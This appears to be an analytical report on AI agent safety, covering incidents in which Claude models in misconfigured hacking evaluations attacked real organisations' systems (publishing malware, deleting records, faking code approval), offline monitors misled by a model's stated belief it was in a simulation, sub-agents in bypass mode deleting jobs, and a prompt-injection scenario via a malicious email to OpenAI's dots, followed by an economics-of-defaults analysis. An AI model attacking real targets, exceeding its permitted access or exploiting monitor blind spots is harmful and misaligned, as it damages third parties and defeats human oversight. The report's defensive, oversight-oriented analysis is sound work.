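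Each test gave Claude a fictional scenario and a target machine, and asked it to retrieve a secret from that machine. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. Because of a mistake in the partner's test environment, it did. In four incidents, Claude then broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic describes them as follows:

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
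|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, and used credentials from one affected system to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly said it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Decided it was on a copy of the whole internet, but stopped after realising this was wrong |
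| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the test because it shared the fictional target's name |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

The Opus 4.7 incident happened in four separate runs, bringing the total to seven. Each of the seven involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, during which no one stopped the model from attacking other people's systems.

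Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in which its models had escaped a sealed sandbox through an unknown vulnerability. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the earliest of these had gone undetected for about three months and argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January and had therefore gone undetected for longer than Casar's office had cited.

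The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and other kinds of tests. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents but no others of similar severity. This makes it fairly unlikely that those transcripts contain many more such incidents, although Claude could repeatedly miss the same kind of incident.

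### What the public safeguards would have stopped

Claude Fable 5, the customer version of Mythos 5, has the same weights but broader filters against hacking. Anthropic found that these filters would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. Auto mode, which many Claude Code customers now get by default, would have blocked two of them. Anthropic checked this after the fact on a handful of known cases, so the results are weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle a new one.

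Anthropic's new offline monitors would have missed the most serious incident, the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Auto mode's classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so it can't be misled this way, but it would also have missed one of the three incidents. Companies that give monitors an agent's reasoning should probably also use a monitor that sees only the agent's actions.

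Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, but later decided that it had given too much weight to Claude's stated beliefs. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models attacked only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems.

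The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its test agents internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran one exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs agents took action against real targets. rud.is attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran with its hacking filters disabled. In the worst case, an agent tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change.

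These testers were outside Anthropic, but they had a version of the product that the public does not get. The people whose systems the agents attacked had no say in the decision to give testers that version. The same concern applies to the selected partners who use Mythos 5 for defensive work without hacking filters. Anthropic says it is developing safety practices for these partners too.

### The controls after the tests

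Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. When a partner misconfigured it, no one was watching in real time and nothing else blocked the connection. Anthropic has since added the live classifier and isolation checks described earlier, and moved its riskier internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a similar classifier for them. Some were still paused at the end of August.

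Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Before the test, a model should try to break out of the sandbox under close human supervision, without internet access. It should stop and report if it succeeds.
- The partner should confirm that the exercise has a solution. An agent that can't complete a task is more likely to look for a way outside it.
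- The prompt should list the permitted targets and actions. It should also tell the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that there is no connection.
- A monitor that knows those limits should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the model breaks them.

If a prompt wrongly says that there is no internet, the model can take a working connection as evidence that it is in a simulation. A prompt that forbids using the internet removes that excuse, because the ban applies even if the connection works. The technical barrier is still much more important than the wording, because Mythos 5 kept attacking despite considerable evidence that its targets were real.

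The practices apply only to partners' hacking tests, not to customers using models with the usual safeguards. Anthropic says it also follows them internally. This division is sensible because someone who needs the filters off for research should accept stricter isolation in return, while a programmer using Fable 5 to fix a website doesn't need to rehearse a sandbox escape first.

METR has begun an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Its agreement gives it wide access to transcripts and to Anthropic's employees, and Anthropic will allow those employees to share confidential information. METR's findings should therefore be considerably more informative than those of a review based on Anthropic's written account.

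### Exemptions, old settings and trusted people

Anthropic had a good reason to remove the hacking filters from its tests. It had no comparable reason for leaving the contractors without biological filters or for letting the employee's sub-agents skip approval. Some red-teamers might need the biological filters off, but that would justify exempting only particular projects, not the whole platform.

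Both of these exemptions were worse because they lasted so long. The employee's main agent launched its sub-agents in bypass mode because of old instructions, and the contractors' setting stayed in place for eleven months. thezvi finds the persistence and scale of such mistakes as worrying as the mistakes themselves. If each exemption from a safeguard expired after, say, 90 days unless somebody renewed it, a forgotten one would cause an annoying interruption instead of a year without protection. Customers could use the same rule for scripts that launch agents in bypass mode.

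The bad setting led to a harmful mistake on the cluster because the sub-agent had broad permissions. Even without approval prompts, it could have done much less damage if its credentials had let it delete only the jobs it had started. This limit would work whether the agent was careless or malicious. It would also be less irritating than an approval prompt, since it would never interrupt an agent cleaning up its own jobs.

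The contractors' access shows how easily a company can trust people because of the system they use. Anthropic applied a setting designed for insiders to everyone on the feedback platforms, although it had not vetted them itself. Employees can also cause harm, by accident or on purpose. Anthropic says that its protections for model weights aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders, and that no frontier developer currently meets that standard. A company can reasonably give its staff more freedom than the public, but it should keep better records of what they and their agents do. Anthropic kept fewer records in the job deletion case, where it had given an employee's agents more freedom.

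Anthropic's monitoring flagged neither the deleted jobs nor the tests that reached real systems. The Risk Report argues that Anthropic would probably notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. thezvi cites the tests to dispute this, saying Anthropic overlooked 141,006 runs with open internet access. That overstates the failure, because Anthropic's figure counts transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and only a few of them involved an attack. The objection is still strong, though, because Anthropic found the first three attacks only after another company's disclosure prompted it to look.

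## Personal and browser agents: rules for staff and settings for consumers

The agents in the cases so far mostly handled code and computing jobs. A personal agent can also read its owner's email, use websites in the owner's name and spend the owner's money. OpenAI announced its personal agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* listed scheduling meetings, arranging travel and budgeting among their tasks. By 2 December, anyone with a Plus subscription could have one, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

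Dots also work unprompted, looking through their owners' apps between conversations, so a malicious email can reach a dot while its owner is asleep. In contrast, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes an older agent, since withdrawn, that began a task when the user picked it from a menu or typed `/agent`.

### What a dot can read and remember

Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. The user chooses which apps to connect, from a selection OpenAI puts at "over 4,000" (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). When the user isn't working with the dot, it uses read-only tools to read those apps and look for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. It can also run scheduled checks between conversations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*).

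The read-only limit is probably the most valuable default a dot has. During background research, it stops the dot from using a connected app to send a message or delete a file, even if an attacker has fooled it. The limit does less to protect information. What the dot reads can influence its later suggestions, and an agent that can open web pages can leak text by putting it in the address of a page it requests. Whether an attacker could exploit this during background research depends on what the dot's browser is allowed to do then.

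OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that a dot begins with context from ChatGPT's memory and then learns how its owner likes to work. That context could include a good deal about a long-standing ChatGPT user. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported in May that ChatGPT's default model would draw more on past chats, uploaded files and Gmail if the user had connected it. Users can delete or correct memories, see some of the context behind an answer, and hold temporary chats that neither use nor update memory. These protections are optional, and someone who never opens the settings may not realise how much context the dot already has.

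App permissions are separate from memory. Restricting ChatGPT's access to an email account doesn't necessarily erase information from that account in its memory. Disconnecting the account is also a separate step in the settings.

An agent with its own browser on a separate machine normally starts without the user's logins, so the user can decide which sites to open to it. An extension such as Claude in Chrome instead works in the user's browser, which may already be signed in to bank and shopping accounts. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* described similar protections in the older ChatGPT agent, which ran in a virtual machine on OpenAI's servers. Its users could log out of websites and delete browsing data, but OpenAI left them to decide how much to reveal.

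### Which actions need approval

The apps that people connect to ChatGPT have several permission levels, which OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* sets out:

| Level | Reading from the app | Making changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks first | Asks first |
| Allow read actions | Allowed | Asks first |
| Allow low-risk actions | Allowed if low-risk | Allows low-risk changes; may ask about or refuse riskier ones |
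| Allow all actions | Allowed | Allowed where the app supports it |

Some actions, such as sending an email, making a purchase or deleting a file, may need extra review. ChatGPT sometimes refuses such an action instead of asking. The standard menu for a whole account doesn't include "Allow all actions", though the option may be available for a single app.

The page doesn't explicitly state which level a new user starts with, but it says that "Allow low-risk actions" applies when no other policy overrides it, which suggests that this is the default. If so, users need to know which actions OpenAI counts as low-risk, but the page gives examples only of riskier ones. OpenAI could clarify both points in two sentences. Its Codex documentation already states the default for that product explicitly.

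OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users decide what a dot can do on its own. The controls it lists include Custom Rules for setting those preferences and a separate check before dots act. The check is consistent with OpenAI's reasoning for Auto-review.

In OpenAI's examples, the owner approves actions that involve money. In one, a dot notices that the price of a television its owner recently bought has dropped by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. In another, which Reynar quotes, an early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. Asking at these points is sensible, but examples from announcements don't establish that every user's dot will ask before every payment or email.

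### From off to on in seven weeks

At launch, Enterprise access was a beta and "off by default", according to OpenAI's release notes, quoted in Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Enterprise Admin Checklist* (2026). OpenAI then ran a preview in which members could use dots only if an administrator enabled them. From 18 November, it made dots available in eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces unless the administrator opted out.

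An administrator who did nothing might therefore have gone from no dots in October to hundreds by December. Each member still has to create a dot and choose what to connect, which makes the change less drastic. Seven weeks is a reasonable time for a large company to decide, but a small organisation whose administrator has another full-time job could easily miss the deadline. Staff who then create dots may assume that someone has approved their use.

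OpenAI tells regulated and Healthcare workspaces to check which of its features are eligible under HIPAA. Anthropic was more cautious when it changed Claude Code's default, keeping organisations that use the HIPAA configuration on manual approval. The changes aren't equivalent, since Anthropic was replacing the reviewer of an existing agent and OpenAI was making a new agent available. Still, OpenAI could have kept the opt-in for healthcare customers with little inconvenience to anyone else.

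### Dots inside OpenAI

OpenAI uses dots itself. According to the launch text that Reynar quotes, dots immediately start investigating when a bug appears in the company's Slack. OpenAI has also tested agents internally in procurement, invoice processing and customer support, and is drawing on that work for "specialist dots", which it is piloting with businesses.

These examples describe tasks, whereas OpenAI's published Codex configuration gives actual settings. The examples don't show whether an employee's dot may send email without approval, whether OpenAI limits which accounts its staff connect, or whether staff have stricter or looser settings than a Plus subscriber.

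Directly comparing a developer's staff rules with its consumer settings requires its rule for staff use of its own agent. Banning a rival's agent from work laptops shows what the developer thinks of that product, but reveals little about how it views the agent it sells. It might trust its own agent more because it controls the servers and can read the logs.

Internally, OpenAI runs agents like OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, under the safeguards described earlier, including agent identities. These safeguards show more than a ban would about what OpenAI thinks a persistent agent needs when it works among the company's own systems. This doesn't establish a gap between OpenAI's internal practice and its consumer defaults, because OpenClaw isn't the product OpenAI sells as dots.

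Specialist dots share one of those features. A company gives each one its own identity, its own credentials and access to the systems it needs for a defined job. The first dot a person gets, which OpenAI calls "an extension of you", instead works on that person's behalf through the accounts they connect. If a specialist dot for invoices goes wrong, the company can cut it off without locking anyone out. The invoice dot also doesn't need access to the finance director's private messages. A personal dot connected to someone's main email account may be able to read years of correspondence when it only needs to find one bill.

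Individuals can get some of the same protection by connecting a second email account that receives only bills and receipts. ChatGPT lets users set separate permissions for each account on the same app, so they could also connect their main account with stricter settings.

The Slack example is risky because a bug report may include text from a customer or a log file, and an agent that starts work as soon as the report appears will read that text before anyone has looked at it. The phishing prompt that Anthropic's staff shared on Slack created the same risk. It would be sensible to give the agent read-only access for the first stage of the investigation and require approval before it changes any code.

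### A malicious email at home and at work

Reynar imagines a software supplier emailing an office manager to say that an annual plan will renew a month early, at a new rate. Suppose instead that an attacker sends this email and hides instructions in it for any agent that reads it to send the company's contracts to an outside address. The outcome depends on the permissions in force. The following cases assume that dots follow the rules OpenAI published for connected apps.

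The first case is a freelancer with a personal account who has connected email and a file store but never granted any lasting approvals. The dot reads the message overnight. Even if the injection works, the dot can't send the contracts, because its tools are read-only. In the morning it reports the new renewal date and suggests sending the contracts to the supplier "to confirm the terms".

A suggestion like this is harder to recognise as an attack when it comes from a dot. In a coding session, an upload that nobody requested is a warning sign, and both Auto-review and auto mode check for actions the user didn't authorise. But a dot is meant to suggest helpful things its owner didn't request. The freelancer may mistake the attacker's suggestion for the initiative OpenAI advertises, and clicking "Allow" would authorise the action.

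Before sending the email, ChatGPT should either refuse or show a card with the app and the proposed action. The separate check might also stop the email. If neither happens, the contracts are safe only if the freelancer notices something is wrong. An email to a stranger is much easier to understand than a shell command, so the freelancer has a better chance of noticing than the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. The card would help most if it showed the recipient's full address, the names of the attachments and that the request came from an incoming message.

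A freelancer who had chosen "Always allow" for the email account might never see a card. OpenAI doesn't offer that choice for actions that need additional safety review, and a saved approval doesn't override its other protections. But if no card appeared, the freelancer would be relying on those protections alone.

Suppose the same email reaches an office manager whose employer manages the ChatGPT workspace. The administrator lets ChatGPT read email but has turned off sending in the workspace's action controls. ChatGPT can still read the malicious instructions and make the same suggestion, but it can't email the contracts through the app, even if the attacker persuades a tired office manager to agree.

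| | Personal account, no lasting approvals | Personal account, "Always allow" for email | Managed workspace, sending removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot reads the malicious email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dot can send email during background research | No | No | No |
| Dot later tries to email the contracts | ChatGPT asks or refuses | May go ahead without asking | Blocked |
| Main remaining protection | The user and OpenAI's checks | OpenAI's checks | The administrator's rule |

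Even with sending turned off, the dot could try to upload the contracts through its browser, or change a file's sharing settings so that outsiders can open it. It could also still find the contracts, because restricting an app's actions doesn't necessarily restrict what ChatGPT retrieves from synced copies of the data. A workplace that leaves sending on depends on the employee reading the card, much as the freelancer does, but unlike the freelancer, employees in managed workspaces can't save "Always allow" for these actions.

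Garner Health made a similar choice when it stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. A freelancer could copy much of this by choosing "Allow read actions" for email and never saving a broader approval. They would give up automatic routine replies, which are some people's main reason for having a dot.

Managed workspaces can also make the same attack worse. In the September rollout, OpenAI let businesses add ChatGPT to Slack and Microsoft Teams and set up shared team tasks. Digital Matters points out that these act with the permissions of the account an administrator connected, not those of the person asking. If that account can open every contract in the company, a malicious message that a team task reads could expose files the office manager isn't allowed to see. OpenAI creates no such connections by default, so the administrator can start with an account that opens only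 the folders the task needs.

Reynar objects that the office manager's dot would tell only the office manager about the new renewal date, when colleagues in operations and finance need it too. Reynar's company sells software that shares such news after a person confirms it. This is a real improvement when the email is genuine, but automatically forwarding a malicious email would expose several more agents to its hidden instructions. A personal dot limits that damage because it tells only its own user. Sharing the new date without the original text would inform colleagues without exposing their agents to the instructions.

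## Why the gaps arise and what keeps them in place

In the malicious-email example, the office manager was safer than the freelancer because an administrator had turned off sending. The lack of an administrator at home explains that difference well. It doesn't explain why Claude Code starts without a sandbox, or why Anthropic's contractors had fewer filters than its customers. Other explanations are available, and several can be true at once, but they predict different patterns:

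| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Staff and customers face different threats | Stricter settings for staff only where customers don't face the threat |
| Customers at home have no administrator | Gaps in safeguards that need someone to run them, but not for businesses |
| Companies test on staff first | Gaps that close within months |
| Friction drives users away | Looser defaults wherever a safeguard interrupts people or breaks their tools |
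| Safeguards cost money to run | Gaps in safeguards that need a lot of computing power |
| Harm falls on the user, not the seller | Strong protection for the company's own systems and weaker protection for the customer's |

### A simple cost model

Suppose a company picks a level of protection, s, to minimise

F(s) + k · p(s) · L

Here F is what friction costs the company in lost work or sales, p is the chance of harm, L is the size of the loss, and k is the share of that loss the company bears. More protection raises F and lowers p. The company keeps adding protection until the next step would cost more in friction than it would save in losses.

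The company bears the whole loss on its own systems, so k = 1. Suppose it bears a tenth of a customer's loss, so k = 0.1. The numbers below are invented and cover one user for one year, with a loss of $10,000 if something goes wrong.

| Protection | Friction (F) | Chance of harm (p) | Company's total cost, k = 1 | Company's total cost, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1,000 | $100 |
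| Automatic review | $30 | 4% | $430 | $70 |
| Automatic review and a sandbox | $130 | 1% | $230 | $140 |
| Both, plus a locked list of addresses | $430 | 0.5% | $480 | $435 |

The company's cheapest choice is automatic review and a sandbox for its own systems, but only automatic review for the customer's. On the customer's systems, expected losses with automatic review alone are $400 a year, of which the company bears $40. A sandbox would cut those losses by $300 and cost $100 in friction. That would be worthwhile for the company and the customer together, but the company's share of the losses would fall by only $30. The company would have to bear more than a third of the losses for the sandbox to pay off for it.

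Even at k = 1, the company rejects the locked list because it would add $300 in friction costs to reduce expected loss by $50. So a missing safeguard isn't always a sign of bad incentives.

In the model, k and L affect the company's choice of default only through their product. The company would choose the same default whether it stood to bear all of a customer's $1,000 loss or a tenth of a $10,000 loss. An outsider who sees a weak default therefore can't tell whether the company thought the threat was small or expected someone else to pay.

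### Who pays when security fails

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One of his examples is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

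Anderson later put the problem more simply in *The Threat*, writing that things break when "Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure". In the model, Alice has a low k, but the law can change that share. According to *The economics of information security* (2007), Britain later reversed its position on who paid for cash-machine fraud.

The terms of service for agents are closer to the old British rule than to the American one. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated 13 November, make users responsible for the actions dots take and the content dots share on their behalf. Users must also provide suitable oversight, which includes reviewing the dot's actions and communications. If a dot makes a mistaken purchase, the user is responsible for the transaction and has to raise the error with the bank or payment provider.

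Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make individual users responsible for "all Actions" that Claude takes for them. Anthropic warns that these actions may not work as the user intended, and that users shouldn't rely on them without checking independently. It limits its total liability to $100 or the user's last six months of payments, whichever is greater. For someone paying $20 a month, that is $120. If an agent destroyed $10,000 worth of that person's work, Anthropic would bear at most 1.2% of the loss under the contract, far below the 10% in the example. Users also agree to cover Anthropic's costs from claims arising out of their use of the service. Anthropic acknowledges that some jurisdictions don't allow all of these limits.

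There are fair reasons for such terms. The company doesn't know what a user's files are worth or whether the user has a backup. The user decides what to connect and which permissions to grant, and would have less reason to be careful if every loss were recoverable. Unlimited liability would also be hard to offer on a cheap subscription. Setting k to 1 for every customer is therefore not obviously ideal.

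The terms depend on users checking what their agents do, but in Anthropic's own experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Anthropic then made auto mode the default, so users now see far fewer commands. The change may well make them safer, but it also means they are responsible for actions they never had a chance to refuse.

OpenAI promises to cover its business customers against certain claims that ChatGPT's output infringes intellectual property, unless the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. Its service terms contain no similar promise for damage done by an agent. Such a promise would raise OpenAI's share of the loss and give customers a reason to leave the safeguards on.

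### Buyers can't see how safe an agent is

A company whose contract protects it from legal claims could still lose customers by selling an unsafe agent, but only if customers can recognise weak security.

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed what can happen when buyers can't judge quality. Its main example is used cars, where the owner knows how good a car is and the buyer doesn't. Suppose the cars' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all of them should sell.

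But at any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell. The average car on the market then has a quality of p/2, which is worth 3/2 × p/2, or three-quarters of p, to a buyer, so nobody will pay p for it. If the price falls, the best remaining cars leave the market and the average quality falls too, so buyers still won't pay the asking price. In this example, no cars sell at any price.

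Anderson used Akerlof's argument to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. He and Tyler Moore later wrote that most users "cannot tell good security from bad" (quoted in *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper*, 2007). Developers therefore get little reward for strengthening their code.

Agents have the same problem. A new user notices on the first day if a sandbox stops a favourite tool from working, but may never find out whether it would have stopped a theft. A company that adds the sandbox immediately gets complaints and loses users, and it gets little credit for the harm it prevents. This would push companies towards weaker protection even if they bore a fairly large share of the losses from attacks.

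The comparison with used cars has limits. AI companies don't fully know the quality of their own products. Anthropic, for example, failed to notice for eleven months that its biological filters were missing. Outsiders can also test an agent and publish what they find, and Akerlof expected private institutions or governments to respond to the problem in some markets. His argument gives good reason to expect downward pressure on security, but it doesn't imply that every agent will be insecure, and Codex's default sandbox is a clear counterexample.

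### People mostly keep the settings they get

Users could close some of the gaps in a few minutes, but research on defaults suggests that most won't. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,354 desktop internet users, nearly all of whom used Google for most of their searches. A browser extension recorded which search engine they used.

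The researchers offered one group of Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. After the two days, these users got no further payment or instructions. Of those who had switched, 66% were still using Bing after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

Among those who kept using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. In a separate group, the researchers asked people to choose a search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2% of Google users in that group chose Bing.

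From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that the effort of switching was negligible but that 34% of users were persistently inattentive. If agent users behave similarly, making a security setting easier to find will do little for people who never think about it. The participants were more educated and had higher incomes than American adults overall, so the percentages may not generalize. But inattention could easily be worse for security settings, because people see their search engine every time they use it, whereas nothing shows them that a sandbox is missing.

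Some people also treat a default as a recommendation. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Participation was 86%, compared with 37% among earlier employees with the same tenure who had to sign up. About three-quarters of the automatically enrolled participants contributed the default 3% of pay, compared with about a tenth of participants hired earlier. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as the company's advice. A new user of an agent could reasonably assume that a company known for safety research had already chosen safe settings.

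Claude Code's old default is a partial exception. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share who had written rules allowing some shell commands was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. The default interrupted these users all day, which reminded them that it existed, and it offered an easy way to stop the interruptions.

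Gaps last longer when the public default is looser than internal practice, as with log export, because nothing prompts users to tighten it. When the default is stricter, as with Codex's network access, users run into the restriction and many will loosen it.

### Reputation, business customers and liability

In the cost model, the company's loss is a fixed fraction of the customer's, but bad publicity can cost a company more than the original damage. If each incident in the invented example cost the company $2,500 in lost business on top of the $1,000 it already bears, automatic review alone would cost it $170 per user, and automatic review with a sandbox would cost $165. The company would then add the sandbox without any change to its contracts.

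Anthropic has a lot of reputation to lose. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says the operational risk of agents going wrong grows as they get more autonomy and access. He says this could hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, security spending, slower deployments or a loss of trust among businesses.

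Reputation protects customers best against failures that become public. A flaw that lets attackers steal files from thousands of people will make the news, but a freelancer's deleted folder probably won't. The freelancer also has to realise that the agent deleted it. Without a record, they are much like the British bank customer who couldn't prove that the cash machine was wrong. Codex and Claude Code save transcripts by default, which helps if the user thinks to check them.

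Business customers have more influence than individuals. They can ask detailed questions before they buy, and a single large contract may be worth more than thousands of individual subscriptions. Anthropic gave Enterprise administrators extra time to review auto mode, and it lets administrators collect Cowork's event logs to ease business customers' worries about losing visibility. Individuals benefit from this influence when the company improves the product for everyone, but less so when it sells the improvement as part of a more expensive plan.

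Companies sometimes have a reason to keep such features out of cheaper plans. Anderson quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1849 that railways left third-class carriages without roofs though roofs cost little. The discomfort stopped passengers who could afford second class from travelling third. Software companies can do the same by disabling features in the cheaper version.

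OpenAI's terms describe administrators on both Business and Enterprise plans, but mention access to logs of employees' use only for Enterprise. A small firm on the Business plan has an administrator, so the lack of one can't explain the difference. We can only guess at OpenAI's motive. Dupuit's argument might explain it, but supporting the logs for many small customers could also cost more than they would pay.

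Liability is harder to put into the model. A court may refuse to enforce part of a contract, and a stranger whose systems an agent damages never agreed to the contract. A company at risk of a rare but enormous judgment may take more care than its average losses would suggest, or it may underestimate the risk because no court has issued one yet.

### How the explanations fit the cases

Developers face different threats from their customers, which explains some of their strictest internal settings. Anthropic has good reason to block outbound traffic from clusters that hold model weights, and few customers have anything as valuable to steal. The difference in threats explains less about how login details are stored. OpenAI's staff configuration keeps them in the operating system's protected store. Individual users have to choose that option themselves, although their accounts are worth stealing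 too.

Households don't get a triage system like OpenAI's because they have no administrator to run it. The protected store doesn't need an administrator, so there must be another reason it isn't required for individuals.

Testing on staff first is a very good explanation for the gap in auto mode. Anthropic's employees used it for months before most customers got it by default, so they took the early risk. Testing is a poor explanation for the gap in Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic announced in October 2025 and still left off by default in November 2026. It could explain OpenAI's caution with Auto-review, but less convincingly the longer users have to answer the prompts themselves.

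Friction better explains why Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, since the sandbox breaks several tools that programmers use every day. Anthropic considers too much friction for experts a failure, just as it does too much trust for non-experts. Wiesen makes a similar point about Codex, which is meant to work without the user's constant attention. Users can also switch between coding agents fairly easily, so an annoying default could quickly cost a company sales. But OpenAI turns its sandbox on by default despite the friction, and friction can't explain why log export is off, since logs don't interrupt anyone.

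Engineering effort, such as OpenAI's work on its Windows sandbox, is a separate factor. A company does most of this work once for all its users. The effort can explain why a safeguard arrives late, but not why a company leaves a finished one off.

Overhead is a poor explanation for why some sandboxes are off by default. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox adds little delay, while Cowork on the user's computer had to start an entire virtual machine. Yet Anthropic leaves off Claude Code's sandbox, the lighter of the two. Overhead is a more plausible reason for not giving every customer a monitor like OpenAI's.

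Some evidence supports the prediction that companies protect themselves better than their customers. Anthropic runs code in claude.ai inside containers that protect its own servers, but leaves the sandbox off on a programmer's laptop. Providers check customers' traffic for misuse that could hurt other people and embarrass the provider, but they don't offer customers the monitoring they run on their own staff's agents. However, both OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly willing to spend money to protect customers. OpenAI built a Windows sandbox that mainly benefits the customer, and Anthropic put Cowork in a virtual machine even though this made it less reliable.

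Different gaps have different explanations. The best explanation for gaps in safeguards on the user's own computer is that the safeguards cause immediate, visible friction, their benefit is rare and hard to see, and the company bears only part of the loss when something goes wrong. Privacy, staffing and running costs matter more in explaining gaps in monitoring.

### When protection also helps sales

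On 7 August 2026, a week before auto mode became the default on Pro, Max and Team plans, Anthropic stopped charging users on those plans for the extra tokens that auto mode's classifier uses. It planned to do the same for Enterprise, API and cloud customers as it extended the default to them. The charge was small, but it gave users a reason to turn the safeguard off.

Anthropic also reports that, among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes. This may overstate the effect, because the most enthusiastic programmers may have adopted auto mode first and would have produced more anyway. More code changes also don't necessarily mean better software. Still, an agent that stops less often will probably get more done. Anthropic says auto mode makes it more practical to leave models such as Opus 5 running for hours, which gives the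 company a commercial reason to absorb the classifier's cost.

Customers can want a safeguard for the same reason. Gusto adopted auto mode because approval prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypass mode. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through managed settings, so it no longer had to maintain lists of permitted commands by hand.

Auto mode seems to reduce both friction and the chance of harm for most users, compared with approval prompts. In the model, a company would make this switch even if it bore none of the customer's losses. So the switch is good for customers, but it is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would give up to protect them. Choosing a sandbox that breaks some tools would be stronger evidence, because it gives up convenience for protection, but so far Anthropic has chosen convenience.

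### Why internal use is sometimes looser

In several of the cases, companies protect their customers better than themselves, which they would not do if they mainly neglected losses that fall on other people.

Some looser internal settings are reasonable trade-offs. OpenAI's engineers need certain websites and internal services all day, and a security team watches for trouble, so blocking every address would disrupt more work and prevent less harm than it would for a new user. Anthropic wrote in a May 2026 article that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. As agents became able to do the work of a person or even a team, there was more to gain from using them. The company gets all the benefit of that work and bears all the loss if it goes wrong, so it may rationally accept a risk that a customer would refuse.

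That reasoning doesn't explain why sub-agents on a sensitive Anthropic cluster ran in bypass mode and deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic bore the damage itself, and nothing suggests that anyone there weighed the risk and accepted it; an agent was following old instructions. In the cost model, somebody chooses the level of protection, but a company can overlook an old setting, just as a Google user can forget to switch back from Bing.

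Incentives inside the company may still have contributed. An employee who skips permission checks saves time, but another team may lose its work as a result, so k can be well below 1 for that employee even when it equals 1 for the company. A rule that individual staff can't override, such as OpenAI's ban on full access, addresses this directly.

Incentives explain even less of the gap involving contractors, and poor oversight is a better explanation. If someone used Claude to help make a biological weapon, the public would bear most of the harm, and Anthropic's share would be much the same whether that person was a contractor or a paying customer. Anthropic had also already built the filters and was running them for customers.

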